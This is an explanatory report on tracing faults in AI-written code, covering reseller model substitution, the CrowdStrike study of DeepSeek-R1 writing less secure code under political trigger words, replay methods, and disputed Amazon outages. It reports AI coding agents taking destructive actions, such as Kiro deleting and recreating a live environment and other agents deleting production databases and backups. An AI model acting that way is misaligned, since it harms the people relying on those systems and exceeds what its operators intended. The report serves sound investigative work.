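When a software team buys access to a model from a reseller, the model name in a trace record may be false. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. They tested three of the resellers, with eight models each, using LLMmap, a program that sends a service a set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar.

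Of the 24 endpoints, 11 matched a model other than the one advertised. At two resellers, the supposed GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Other mismatches were milder, such as a supposed Gemini 2.0 Flash that resembled the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash.

To measure the method's error rate, Zhang and colleagues set up six services whose models they knew, three honest and three with a substitute. LLMmap was right 96% of the time and wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time. At that rate, they would expect fewer than one false alarm among 24 honest endpoints, so error alone is unlikely to explain 11 flagged endpoints. However, the real services may be harder to judge than the test ones, and Zhang and colleagues caution that a match supports but does not prove a model's identity.

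A seller that substitutes a cheaper model for only some requests is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this. The tester runs a copy of the advertised model and measures how unlikely that model would be to write each of the service's answers. The test then adjusts for differences in settings and counts the answers that are still very unlikely.

With 200 requests, costing under 16 cents, the test caught a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. It wrongly flagged each of the 26 endpoints with no substitution at most 6.9% of the time. But in one set-up with longer answers, it never caught a 10% substitution of Qwen3.6-27B for the next release, Qwen3.8-27B. Investigators often need to distinguish two versions of one model. The tester must also have the model's weights, so nobody outside the companies that make Claude and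 GPT models can test them this way.

All these tests measure the service on the day they are run, so a clean result in December is almost no evidence about code the service wrote in August.

*DiFR* (2025) proposes a check that could work on old answers. The provider and the checker use the same random seed, and the checker recomputes the tokens on a trusted copy of the model. The shared seed leaves little room for legitimate differences, so the saved answer is evidence of how the provider ran the model. The method detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens and also caught sampling errors and simulated bugs. For a closed model such as Claude, the developer would have to let an auditor use the weights, and the team would need to keep the context as well as the answer.

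### What a serving identifier would contain

A simpler remedy would be for the model developer to attach a serving identifier to every answer, and for coding agents to save it in the trace record. It would have to change whenever any of the following changed:

| Part of the service | A change it would have revealed |
|---|---|
| Weights | OpenAI's updates to "chat-latest" |
| Serving software, including the compiler | The error in choosing tokens |
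| Chip type, server configuration and numerical precision | The corrupted output from TPU servers |
| Group of servers that answered | The misrouted Sonnet 4 requests |
| Safety classifiers and sampling settings | An update that altered which answers the service allowed |
| Built-in instructions and defaults | The word limits and lower effort in Claude Code |

If a different company makes the harness, that company would have to supply the last part. The identifier must also be attached to each answer, since two Sonnet 4 requests in the same minute could reach different servers. After a fault, the developer could publish the affected identifiers and teams could search for them. This would work only if the identifier changed when the system did, just as a carmaker can find the cars with a faulty part only if the part's number changed with its design.

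Providers have said little publicly about why they don't disclose such details. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four of them about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Providers probably withhold information about chips, precision and routing partly because it would help rivals estimate their costs and copy their engineering. Customers might also ask for refunds if they could prove they had received degraded service.

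Providers also have security reasons to withhold technical details. Chauvin and colleagues note that researchers have used log probabilities to work out parts of a commercial model's hidden design. Details that look harmless can therefore expose trade secrets. If a provider announced each change to its safety classifiers, attackers would know when to retry blocked requests.

These are good reasons to keep the configuration private, but much weaker reasons to withhold a meaningless code that only the provider can match to a configuration. OpenAI's fingerprint already works roughly this way. A code would still show customers how often the service changed, which some providers may not want, but it would also help providers investigate complaints. In 2025, Anthropic was sorting through contradictory complaints about several models on three kinds of hardware. With a code attached to each complaint,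 its engineers could have grouped the complaints by server configuration without reading anyone's conversation.

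## The DeepSeek trigger-word tests: did model and context cause the flaw?

To find out what caused a fault, an investigator has to repeat the task many times, with and without the suspected cause. The US security company CrowdStrike did this in 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It reported that R1 wrote less secure code when the request mentioned places and groups politically sensitive in China. The evidence for that effect is weaker than the headlines suggested, but investigators could use much the same test design.

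### What CrowdStrike tested

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 coding tasks from ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. Every request began with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". The researchers added a setting ("for an industrial control system"), a political phrase ("based in Tibet"), both or neither. None of the additions was relevant to the task. The researchers sent each task five times with each of the 121 versions of the instruction, for a total of 30,250 requests per model.

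Another language model then scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check its scores, a CrowdStrike analyst scored 85 answers by hand, and the scoring model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

With nothing added to the prompt, 19% of R1's code was vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike also tested a smaller version of R1 and two Western models that it did not name. *CrowdStrike says it found a killswitch in DeepSeek* (Bushell-Embling, 2025) gives their rates with nothing added as 43% for the smaller R1, 16% for a Western model with 120 billion parameters and 51% for one with 70 billion.

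The researchers ran R1's published weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have affected the answers. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't deliberately train R1 to write insecure code. It guesses that political training taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things in general, and that this association affects its code. A reliable change in the flaw rate is enough for causal attribution, even if the mechanism is unknown.

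CrowdStrike sells security products and advertises them on the same page as the results, so it benefits from publicity about a new kind of risk.

### How strong is the evidence?

The 27.2% comes from at most 250 answers, five for each of 50 tasks. If the 19% also comes from 250, a gap this wide would appear by chance about 3% of the time. That would be reasonable evidence from a single comparison, but CrowdStrike had 120 altered instructions to compare with the plain one, and three or four would probably differ this much by chance. CrowdStrike reports that several phrases had statistically significant effects, but the Tibet figure is the only such rate in its November report. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected cherry-picking for this reason.

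The comparison also changes two things at once, the industrial control system and Tibet. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes some CrowdStrike figures that The Washington Post had published in September. When the request mentioned an industrial control system but no region or group, 22.8% of the answers had flaws. If both sets of figures come from the same tests, almost half of the increase came from the control system. Adding Tibet raised the rate from 22.8% to 27.2%, and 250 answers on each side are too few to distinguish that increase from chance.

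The September figures include a much larger effect. When the Islamic State was to run the control system, 42.1% of the answers were unsafe. R1 refused 61% of requests for that group, so the rate may be based on only about 100 answers, but a gap of 19 points is much less likely to be due to chance.

At least one team tried to reproduce the result and could not. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by gersonkroiz, describes running 20 tasks five times each with two of the political triggers and with a neutral control. The team found no noticeable difference there, with yes-or-no questions about particular flaws, or on 282 tasks from an existing security test.

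This is only weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. With 100 answers per group, a real rise from 19% to 27.2% would reach statistical significance less than a third of the time. The team's judge also rated 85% of the code vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for an increase. gersonkroiz cautioned that the team had no security background and that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design.

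*SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) tested whether code becomes less secure when the request mentions an industry, such as healthcare or nuclear power. Across six models, security scanners flagged 14.0% of the code from neutral requests and 11.4% of the code from industry requests, a difference that could be due to chance. The study used no political triggers, and R1 returned code for only 43% of its requests. Its tests of single industries could reliably detect only gaps of about nine percentage points or larger, so they could easily have missed an effect as small as the one CrowdStrike reported for Tibet.

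Taken together, the results suggest that some phrases probably do affect R1's code, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

### Why one rerun proves so little

Suppose CrowdStrike's two rates are exactly right, and an investigator runs one task once with the added words and once without. There is a 22% chance that only the run with the words has a flaw, which would correctly suggest that the words make flaws more likely. There is a 14% chance that only the run without them has a flaw, which would suggest the opposite. The remaining 64% of the time, both runs have a flaw or neither does, and the investigator learns almost nothing.

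Runs differ mainly because a model chooses each token partly at random. According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), outputs for the same request can differ by as little as a renamed variable or as much as the whole algorithm. Setting the temperature to zero removes that random choice but doesn't make the output fully repeatable. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o mini still gave different outputs about a quarter of the time.

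Much of the remaining variation comes from how busy the server is. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order can change the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. A small difference of this kind can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks first, and the rest of the code may then differ.

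The AI company Thinking Machines Lab says varying load is the main reason nearly all model services give inconsistent answers (quoted in Willison, 2025). Its researchers sent one open-weight model the same request 1,000 times and received 80 different answers (msuiche, *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable*). The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens.

The investigator can't recreate the mix of other users' requests that shared the server during the original session. But they can alternate runs between the original context and the changed one, so that server load and any unannounced change in how the model is served affect both about equally.

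### Replaying a session

A replay starts by restoring everything the model received, word for word. Even tidying the text could affect the result, since *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) cites several studies in which changes to spacing, punctuation or the order of examples shifted models' performance substantially. Some assistants also store memories of a user's preferences from earlier conversations. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) identifies 17 requests for which ChatGPT wrote safe code without a stored memory and vulnerable code after the researchers planted one.

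A simplified replay could therefore rule out a model that caused the flaw. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained models on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversation. The models seemed normal in standard tests but gave harmful answers more often when their instructions were about coding.

The investigator then needs a test for the particular fault. CrowdStrike counted any serious vulnerability, but someone investigating the clinic's invoice page would test only whether each new page checked for a login. Attacking the page is a better test than scanning its code. Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A.S.E 2.0*, tried both methods on almost 29,000 working pieces of AI-written code, and the scanners missed 40% of the pieces that a real attack broke.

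Once the test is ready, the investigator can compare flaw rates while changing one thing at a time. Yu and colleagues did this with 145 tasks based on real vulnerabilities. In one task, the model had to write code that reads the size of a GIF image, and a width of zero would crash the program. GPT-5.4 wrote vulnerable code in every run with four different selections of files from the project. When the selection included another image reader that rejected a zero width, GPT-5.4 copied the check and its code was safe in every run.

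Across the tasks where the project contained insecure code of the same kind, adding one such example to the context increased the share of working but exploitable code by 6.3 percentage points. Adding irrelevant code of the same length in the same place increased it by only 0.6 points. Investigators should include a placebo like this, because otherwise they can't tell whether the content of a file mattered or only the extra length.

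Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran found that the neutral versions of their industry requests changed more than intended. All nine left out the example and precise specification, and three described a different operation. They had also made a version that changed only the terminology, which was a much fairer comparison.

Coding agents choose which files to read and may choose differently each time. In Yu and colleagues' tests, agents saw the project's relevant security check in only 27% to 36% of sessions. An investigator can replay just the final step, with the files the model originally read, to test what the model did with them. Restarting the agent from the original request also tests how it searched. If the fault disappears only when the agent restarts, a poor search was probably part of the cause.

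### The excess fraction

Call the flaw rate in the original conditions *p*₁ and the rate after removing the suspected cause *p*₀. The share of flaws that would not have occurred without that cause is:

excess fraction = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) ÷ *p*₁

By CrowdStrike's figures, 1,000 answers with the added words would include 272 flawed ones, compared with 190 without them. The difference of 82 is about 30% of 272. So if someone finds a flaw in code that R1 wrote for a control system in Tibet, there is about a 30% probability that the added words caused it, and the flaw would more likely have been there anyway.

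Many civil disputes depend on whether something was "more likely than not" the cause, a probability above 50%. The excess fraction passes 50% only when *p*₁ is more than twice *p*₀, so R1's rate would have had to exceed 38%, double the 19% baseline. In the clinic example, the outdated sentence about the gateway raised the rate from 3% to 94%, an excess fraction of 97%. The excess fraction for using the original model instead of its rival was only 2%. These fractions can add up to more than 100%, because a flaw may need both a bad instruction and a model that follows it.

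The calculation assumes that the replay matches the original conditions and that the average applies to the case being investigated. CrowdStrike's average covers 50 tasks, and the added words could have had no effect on most of them and a large effect on a few. An investigator should therefore replay the actual task.

It also assumes that the suspected cause never prevents a flaw. Suppose the added words caused 150 flaws per 1,000 answers and prevented 68. The total would still rise from 190 to 272, but the words would have caused 150 of the 272, or 55%. The excess fraction is therefore a minimum, and the doubling rule is only a rough guide. A rate that more than doubles is good evidence that the suspected cause was responsible, but a smaller rise doesn't prove it wasn't.

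### How many runs are enough

Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't real and a 20% risk of missing one that is. The number of runs needed on each side is then about:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

Rare flaws are expensive to study because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, and that difference is small. The costs in the table are based on 38 cents a run, the average in Yu and colleagues' study, where about 100,000 runs cost $38,000. Replaying long agent sessions would cost more.

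| Flaw rates to tell apart | Runs on each side | Cost of both sides |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | 80 | $60 |
| 27.2% and 19% | 410 | $310 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 | $1,750 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 23,500 | $17,900 |

These numbers are enough to show that two rates differ, but not that one is more than double the other. If 2,300 runs on each side produced 46 flaws on one side and 23 on the other, the true excess fraction could plausibly be from 18% to 70%. For CrowdStrike's result, with 250 answers on each side, the range is about 3% to 50%.

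A company that has lost millions of dollars, as Moonwell's borrowers did, can afford even the most expensive option in the table. That is usually too much to spend on an ordinary bug, and the team would do better to spend the money on tests.

### Compared with what?

The excess fraction depends heavily on the baseline. Here is R1's 27.2% compared with several of the published rates:

| Baseline | Flawed code | Excess fraction |
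|---|---|---|
| Western 120-billion model, nothing added | 16% | 41% |
| R1, nothing added | 19% | 30% |
| R1, control system but no region | 22.8% | 16% |
| Western 70-billion model, nothing added | 51% | None |

Neither the top row, which favors DeepSeek's critics, nor the bottom row, which favors its defenders, is a fair test of the model, because the Western models' rates come from requests without the added words. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the context, a test has to change one and keep the other the same.

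The right baseline depends on the decision being made. A software team that has just upgraded its model wants to know whether the previous version would have made the same mistake, while a team choosing a supplier wants to compare rival models. If the complaint is that the team should not have used AI at all, the baseline is a competent programmer. On CrowdStrike's figures, any baseline below 13.6% would make the excess fraction greater than half. For example, if competent programmers made such errors 10% of the time, the excess fraction would be 63%.

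The human baseline is the hardest to measure because a programmer who has written the invoice page once will remember it, while a model starts afresh on every run. The investigator would need dozens or hundreds of programmers to write the page once each, with the same instructions and similar time pressure. A smaller study could still be useful if almost all the programmers included the check missing from the flawed code.

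### Do newer versions write safer code?

Newer versions are generally safer, with important exceptions. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models from seven companies 119 short programming tasks, 100 times each, and tested whether the resulting 380,800 programs worked and were secure. In every family, the newest flagship produced working, secure code more often than the oldest one did.

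OpenAI's models improved the most. The share of attempts that produced working but insecure code fell from about 30% for GPT-4o to about 10% for GPT-5, then rose slightly to 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was 28%.

Some newer models clearly did worse than their predecessors on particular weaknesses, which these averages don't show. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never wrote code with an integer overflow, in which a number becomes too large for the space reserved for it, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of any new model. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, wrote less secure code than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 most common weaknesses. An investigator therefore needs figures for the specific weakness and can't assume an upgrade made the code safer.

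When nearly every model makes the same mistake, comparing models would make none of them appear responsible. For example, nearly every model failed to remove line breaks from text before writing it to a log, which lets an attacker forge log entries. The excess fraction for this flaw would be close to zero with another model as the baseline, even if a careful programmer would have avoided the flaw.

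The programming language can matter as much as the model. Among working programs that check signed login tokens, 73% of those in Go were insecure, compared with 4% in Python. Python's library requires the programmer to specify which signing method to accept, so the models almost always specified one. For a flaw in the Go code, an investigator might reasonably count the library's design among the causes.

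Santos de Moura and colleagues did not test any Claude or GPT-6 models, and writing one short function is much simpler than changing a large project. Their results can suggest which model versions and weaknesses to suspect, but they are no substitute for replaying the task.

### When the version is no longer available

DeepSeek published R1's weights, so anyone with suitable hardware and a saved copy can repeat CrowdStrike's test years from now. The developer of a closed model decides when to withdraw each version, and after that outsiders can no longer measure how often that version makes a particular mistake.

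Old test results can fill part of the gap. For the four oldest closed models in their study, Santos de Moura and colleagues used results that other researchers had collected. These show how a version handled standard tasks, but not what it would have done with the investigator's files and instructions. The next version is an unreliable substitute, as the differences between GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.6 Luna show.

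The investigator can still test the context on other models. If removing the sentence about the gateway fixed the invoice page with three available models, it would probably have fixed it with the withdrawn one too. But this wouldn't show whether the withdrawn version was more prone to the error than competing models.

A developer that has kept the weights could run the replay itself, preferably with an outside auditor present. A software team that finds a serious flaw while the version is still on sale should run the replay immediately and save the results. If nobody finds the flaw until after the version is withdrawn, the team may never learn whether a different version would have avoided it.

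## Amazon's disputed outages: who decides whether AI was the cause

Outsiders could test DeepSeek-R1 because its weights were public. But when software fails inside a company, the company usually holds the logs, the context and the affected system, and it decides how much to release. In early 2026 the Financial Times twice linked outages at Amazon to AI tools, and both times Amazon blamed user error. They disagree mainly about which part of what happened to call the cause, and the records that could settle the remaining questions are private.

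### The deletion in December 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is Amazon's cloud computing business. One of its services, Cost Explorer, shows customers what they are spending. In mid-December 2025 it stopped working in part of China.

The Financial Times based its account on four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes to the system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the set of cloud resources the service ran on, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them, and the engineers didn't need the second person's approval that AWS would normally require.

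The newspaper reported a second outage involving another Amazon tool, Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent fix a problem without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

In its published reply, Amazon attributes the December event to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". A role (a named set of permissions) was set up wrongly, and Amazon argues that this could have happened with any developer tool or with manual work. The event affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customers contacted the company about it. A spokesperson quoted by Reuters placed it in one of the two regions in mainland China. Amazon also said that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting by default, and that the involvement of AI tools was "a coincidence".

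That last remark is an admission that an AI tool was involved. In its published reply, Amazon doesn't mention Kiro or the deletion, and it calls the interruption brief without saying how long it lasted, so it doesn't dispute most of the newspaper's account of December.

The clearest factual dispute is about the second outage. Amazon first said the outage had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, then called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the fault was in an internal system outside AWS. However, AWS's statement to The Decoder describes one event and then lists safeguards added "following these events", although the plural may only be careless wording.

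### The retail outages of March 2026

Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports four high-severity incidents in a single week in March, including one that kept shoppers on Amazon's site from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. At the time, Amazon blamed "a software code deployment", according to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*.

Amazon discussed the outages at a meeting on 10 March. The Financial Times obtained a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning each fault did widespread damage. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors and dated the start of the pattern to the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting, according to the newspaper, which saw both versions.

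Amazon replied that only one of the week's incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In the one incident, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon described even this incident as "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have.

The note and Amazon's count could both be accurate. Amazon counted one week's outages, while the note covered several months. A change an engineer makes on an AI tool's advice is also AI-assisted, even if the engineer types every character.

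"Unrelated to AI" is harder to defend, since the engineer followed the tool's advice. Amazon could argue that an engineer who read the wiki directly would have made the same mistake. That is possible, but the engineer might also have noticed how old the page was. A replay could help here, as with the clinic's outdated sentence about the gateway. An investigator would ask the tool the same question with the old page and with a corrected one, then have some engineers work from the old page without the tool.

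The two sides also disagree about what Amazon did next. The Financial Times reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, planned to require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon says it introduced no such requirement. In documents that CNBC obtained, Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the site's most important parts and admitted that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established. Amazon may have considered the approval rule and dropped it, or the newspaper may have misread a proposal. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, a university commentary, presents the extra reviews as fact.

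The answer matters for tracing as well as for safety, because to enforce a rule about AI-assisted changes, Amazon would have to identify those changes, which would give investigators the list they need.

### Actions, advice and code

AI tools can contribute to an outage in at least three ways, which leave different evidence:

| What the tool did | Example | Records an investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
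| Acted on a live system | Kiro deleting the environment | Commands with times, who or what issued each one, permissions, approvals |
| Advised a person | The wrong advice in March | The conversation, the wiki page as it stood that day, the engineer's own changes |
| Wrote code that failed later | A faulty line in a released program | The commit, trace record, transcript and release identifier |

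Git blame would be little help with December's failure, because an environment was deleted and there is no faulty line of code to trace. It could find the engineer's March change if it was in a repository, but the commit would probably carry only the engineer's name.

A log of commands helps with the first kind of failure only if it distinguishes the agent's commands from the engineer's. If Kiro worked through the engineer's own account, the deletion of the environment might be logged under the engineer's name. Software teams can avoid this by giving each agent its own account and permissions.

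Amazon's statement that no AI-written code was involved also depends on records of who or what wrote every change behind the March outages. The company may have these records in its own tools' logs, but it didn't explain in its public statement how it checked.

AI agents have also destroyed live systems outside Amazon. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes one that deleted a company's production database during a code freeze in July 2025. In April 2026, another deleted a start-up's database and its backups in nine seconds. These cases make the reported deletion at AWS more believable, but they don't show how often agents do this or whether people do it less often.

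### Contributing factors instead of one root cause

Engineers who analyse outages often list the contributing factors, the conditions that combined to produce the failure, rather than name a single root cause. For each factor, they ask whether the failure would still have happened without it. The choice of a single root cause depends on where they stop asking questions. If an engineer had too many permissions, for example, investigators could still ask who granted them and why nobody noticed.

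The published accounts of the December outage describe three factors: the model's choice to delete the environment, the permissions that allowed it, and the lack of a second approval. As a hypothetical example of how they combine, suppose Kiro chooses deletion in 20 of every 1,000 similar repairs and nothing stops it.

| Change to the original conditions | Outages per 1,000 repairs |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
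| A role that cannot delete a live environment | 0 |
| A second person who stops nine deletions in ten | 2 |
| A model that chooses deletion a tenth as often | 2 |

With these numbers, any one of the three changes would prevent at least 90% of the outages. The permissions would be a cause, as Amazon says, but Amazon would be wrong to deny that the AI was also a cause.

Kiro's request for authorisation could be a fourth factor. If Kiro asks by default before acting, either someone had switched the request off, which would be a problem with the settings, or someone approved the deletion, which would be a problem with how people read such requests. Amazon's statements don't show which happened.

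Even if any tool could have caused the outage, attributing it to Kiro depends on how likely it would have been without Kiro. If Kiro deleted the environment in 20 of 1,000 hypothetical repairs, and engineers working by hand would have deleted it in 1, using Kiro would account for 19 of the 20 outages. If the engineers would also have deleted it in 20, using Kiro would have made no difference to the number of outages.

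Amazon was still sensible to start with permissions and review. If a role can't delete a live environment, no model or engineer using that role can delete it by mistake. Afterwards AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. Peer review is a normal remedy for human mistakes, though The Decoder finds the change hard to reconcile with blaming the user. A better objection to "user error" is that an individual engineer doesn't normally set the company's approval rules. If the newspaper is right about the missing approval, AWS itself had left that gap.

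The new safeguards also don't help Kiro's other customers, who would want to know how often it chooses deletion. Neither Amazon's statements nor The Decoder's account names the model version Kiro was using, so customers can't tell whether they have the same one.

### Who can check Amazon's account?

Amazon wrote an internal postmortem on the December outage and says its review process for such events is more than two decades old. The postmortem is probably the best existing account of the outage, since its purpose is to prevent a repeat. But Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial interest in a public finding of user error.

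The Financial Times's account has weaknesses too. Its sources for the December outage were anonymous and may have known only part of the story. Amazon says the newspaper corrected some of its first claims about March. Even the deleted reference to AI is ambiguous, because an editor might have removed it for being either wrong or embarrassing.

Amazon has also said that it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools. Comparing how often incidents occur with and without AI tools is the right approach, but The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* notes that the company provided no data for others to analyse. A useful release would give the number of changes made with and without AI tools, and the number of incidents that followed each type of change, over the same months and for similar systems.

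### Microsoft's outage of November 2026

Microsoft published far more about a much larger failure. On 12 November 2026, customers around the world lost access to Outlook email and many other Microsoft 365 services. The disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, based on the start and end times in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026).

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) blames a hidden defect in the company's gateway servers, which pass traffic to the email service. The defect had done no harm for more than three months. It was exposed when maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft considers this combination of conditions normal and harmless without the defect.

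The Microsoft 365 outage came from an update in July. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, explains that Microsoft had run its load tests on machines with fewer processor cores, where the problem was milder. As servers failed, their traffic moved to other servers and overwhelmed them. Within two hours, more than 80% were unresponsive. Engineers could not quickly reverse such an old change with their normal tools, so they had to write a new update.

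This account lets an outsider follow the mechanism and question each factor, and customers could compare it with their own experience. Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, reports losing email for nearly 18 hours and points out that one of Microsoft's records put the start about six hours too early.

Customers have no such way to check whether AI was involved. On 13 November, Microsoft said the outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*. In the same statement, Microsoft blamed a network capacity upgrade. Two days later, in its preliminary report, it blamed the July update instead. Because Microsoft changed its explanation so quickly, its denial that AI was involved is weak evidence unless it explains how it checked.

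The denial is also unclear. It could mean that no agent was operating the network that day, or that no model had helped write the July update. Woodruff takes it to rule out AI-written code and accepts that nobody can point to an outage such code has caused. This offers limited reassurance while only the companies have records of who wrote what. Microsoft also has a commercial interest. Charles Lamanna, the executive who posted its public summary, is responsible for Copilot and agents.

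If a coding agent had helped with the July update, a transcript kept for only 30 days would have been deleted long before the outage.

### What an independent investigator would need

To settle the December dispute, an investigator from outside Amazon would need the full session log, including the model version, Kiro's settings and the history of the engineer's permissions. They would also need every draft of the postmortem, given what happened to the March briefing note. The engineers would need to be able to speak without risking their jobs.

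The investigator could then give the original request to Kiro's original model, another model and engineers working by hand, in a copy of the environment with no customers on it. This comparison is needed to test Amazon's "any developer tool" argument. Amazon would have to provide access but should not be able to edit the findings.

There are good reasons not to do this after every outage. The logs could expose customers' data or help an attacker, and 13 hours without cost reports in one region hardly justifies a public inquiry, though an outage on the scale of Microsoft's does. For smaller outages, a company could publish a few facts that reveal little sensitive information: whether an agent acted on the system, which model version it used, what its permissions allowed and who approved the action. Without a court order or a regulator's demand, the company can choose to publish none of them.

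## The EU Product Liability Directive: what attribution is worth in court

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, lets courts order a company to hand over records to people who claim that a defective product, including software, has harmed them. It covers products that go on the market from 9 December 2026. People injured by AI-written code will rarely need to prove which model wrote it, because the company that sold the product is liable anyway. Attribution is more useful to that company, which may try to recover the money it pays from the model developer. The Directive doesn't compensate businesses for sales lost in an outage, so they have to rely mainly on their contracts.

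### Liability without fault

Under the Directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They don't have to prove that anyone was careless, as they would in an ordinary negligence claim, so a manufacturer that tested its product carefully is still liable if the product was defective. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

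The previous directive, from 1985, defined products as movable goods and electricity, which left it unclear whether software counted as a product. The new directive explicitly covers software, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Open-source projects with no commercial activity are exempt, but a company that builds such a project's code into a product it sells is liable for defects in that code.

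An injured person can claim from the manufacturer of the finished product and from the manufacturer of any component that made it defective. They can collect the full sum from either, and the companies then divide the cost. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from the importer.

Manufacturers can avoid liability by proving one of several defences. One covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge available to anyone, so a model developer could hardly use this defence for a weakness that researchers had already published. A survey by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026) lists nine countries that are keeping the defence, including Germany. Finland's draft law leaves it out. Another defence is that the product was safe when it went on sale, but it does not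 cover defects from software that the manufacturer still controls, including updates.

### Twenty-seven national laws

The directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which the 27 member states have to pass by 9 December. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by August. Another twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. Several drafts were due for adoption in the autumn, so more states have probably finished by now.

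France took more than ten years to adopt the 1985 directive, and Michot and Kristensen (2026), in *The New EU Product Liability Reform*, expect another long delay. They expect French courts to interpret existing law in light of the new Directive in the meantime. In 2027, the same faulty software could therefore lead to a stronger claim in Hungary than in Spain.

The start date also complicates matters because a program and the model that wrote it are separate products. The new rules cover the software in a medical pump that first goes on sale in 2027. But if the pump's maker wrote that software with a model version released in October 2026, the model developer could argue that only the old rules apply to the model. An update that substantially changed the model would bring it under the new rules.

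### Is AI-written code a product?

The Directive's articles do not mention AI-written code. The best guidance is in the recitals, the explanatory text before the articles, which helps courts interpret the law but does not bind them. Under recital 13, companies that provide AI systems count as manufacturers. Information, such as e-books or "the mere source code of software", does not count as a product under the same recital.

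This exclusion fits a 2021 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice about an Austrian newspaper. The newspaper had mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a skin reaction. The court decided that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

No court has yet applied recital 13 to a coding agent. A model developer would probably argue that it is not liable because its model only supplied text, which the software team turned into a product. The word "mere" supports this argument by distinguishing code that someone reads from a program that runs and does damage. The software team sells the running program, so it can't use the exclusion.

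An injured person could reply that the code became a component. The Directive defines a component as any item, tangible or intangible, that is integrated into a product, and the code inside a pump fits that definition. It is harder to show that the model developer manufactured the code. The software team decided what to build, gave the instructions and accepted the result, and the model developer may never have known the code existed.

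A component maker also has a defence if the defect is due to the product's design or to instructions from the product's manufacturer. In the invented case of the clinic's invoice page, the outdated sentence about the gateway was such an instruction. The model developer could use the defence only if someone had kept the context containing that sentence.

The injured person has a better argument if they treat the coding agent itself as the defective product, like a machine that makes weak bolts. The Directive clearly covers AI systems, and under recital 32 a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. A warning that the model makes mistakes would not be enough to avoid liability, because warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The model developer would also owe the injured person no less if a reviewer had missed the error.

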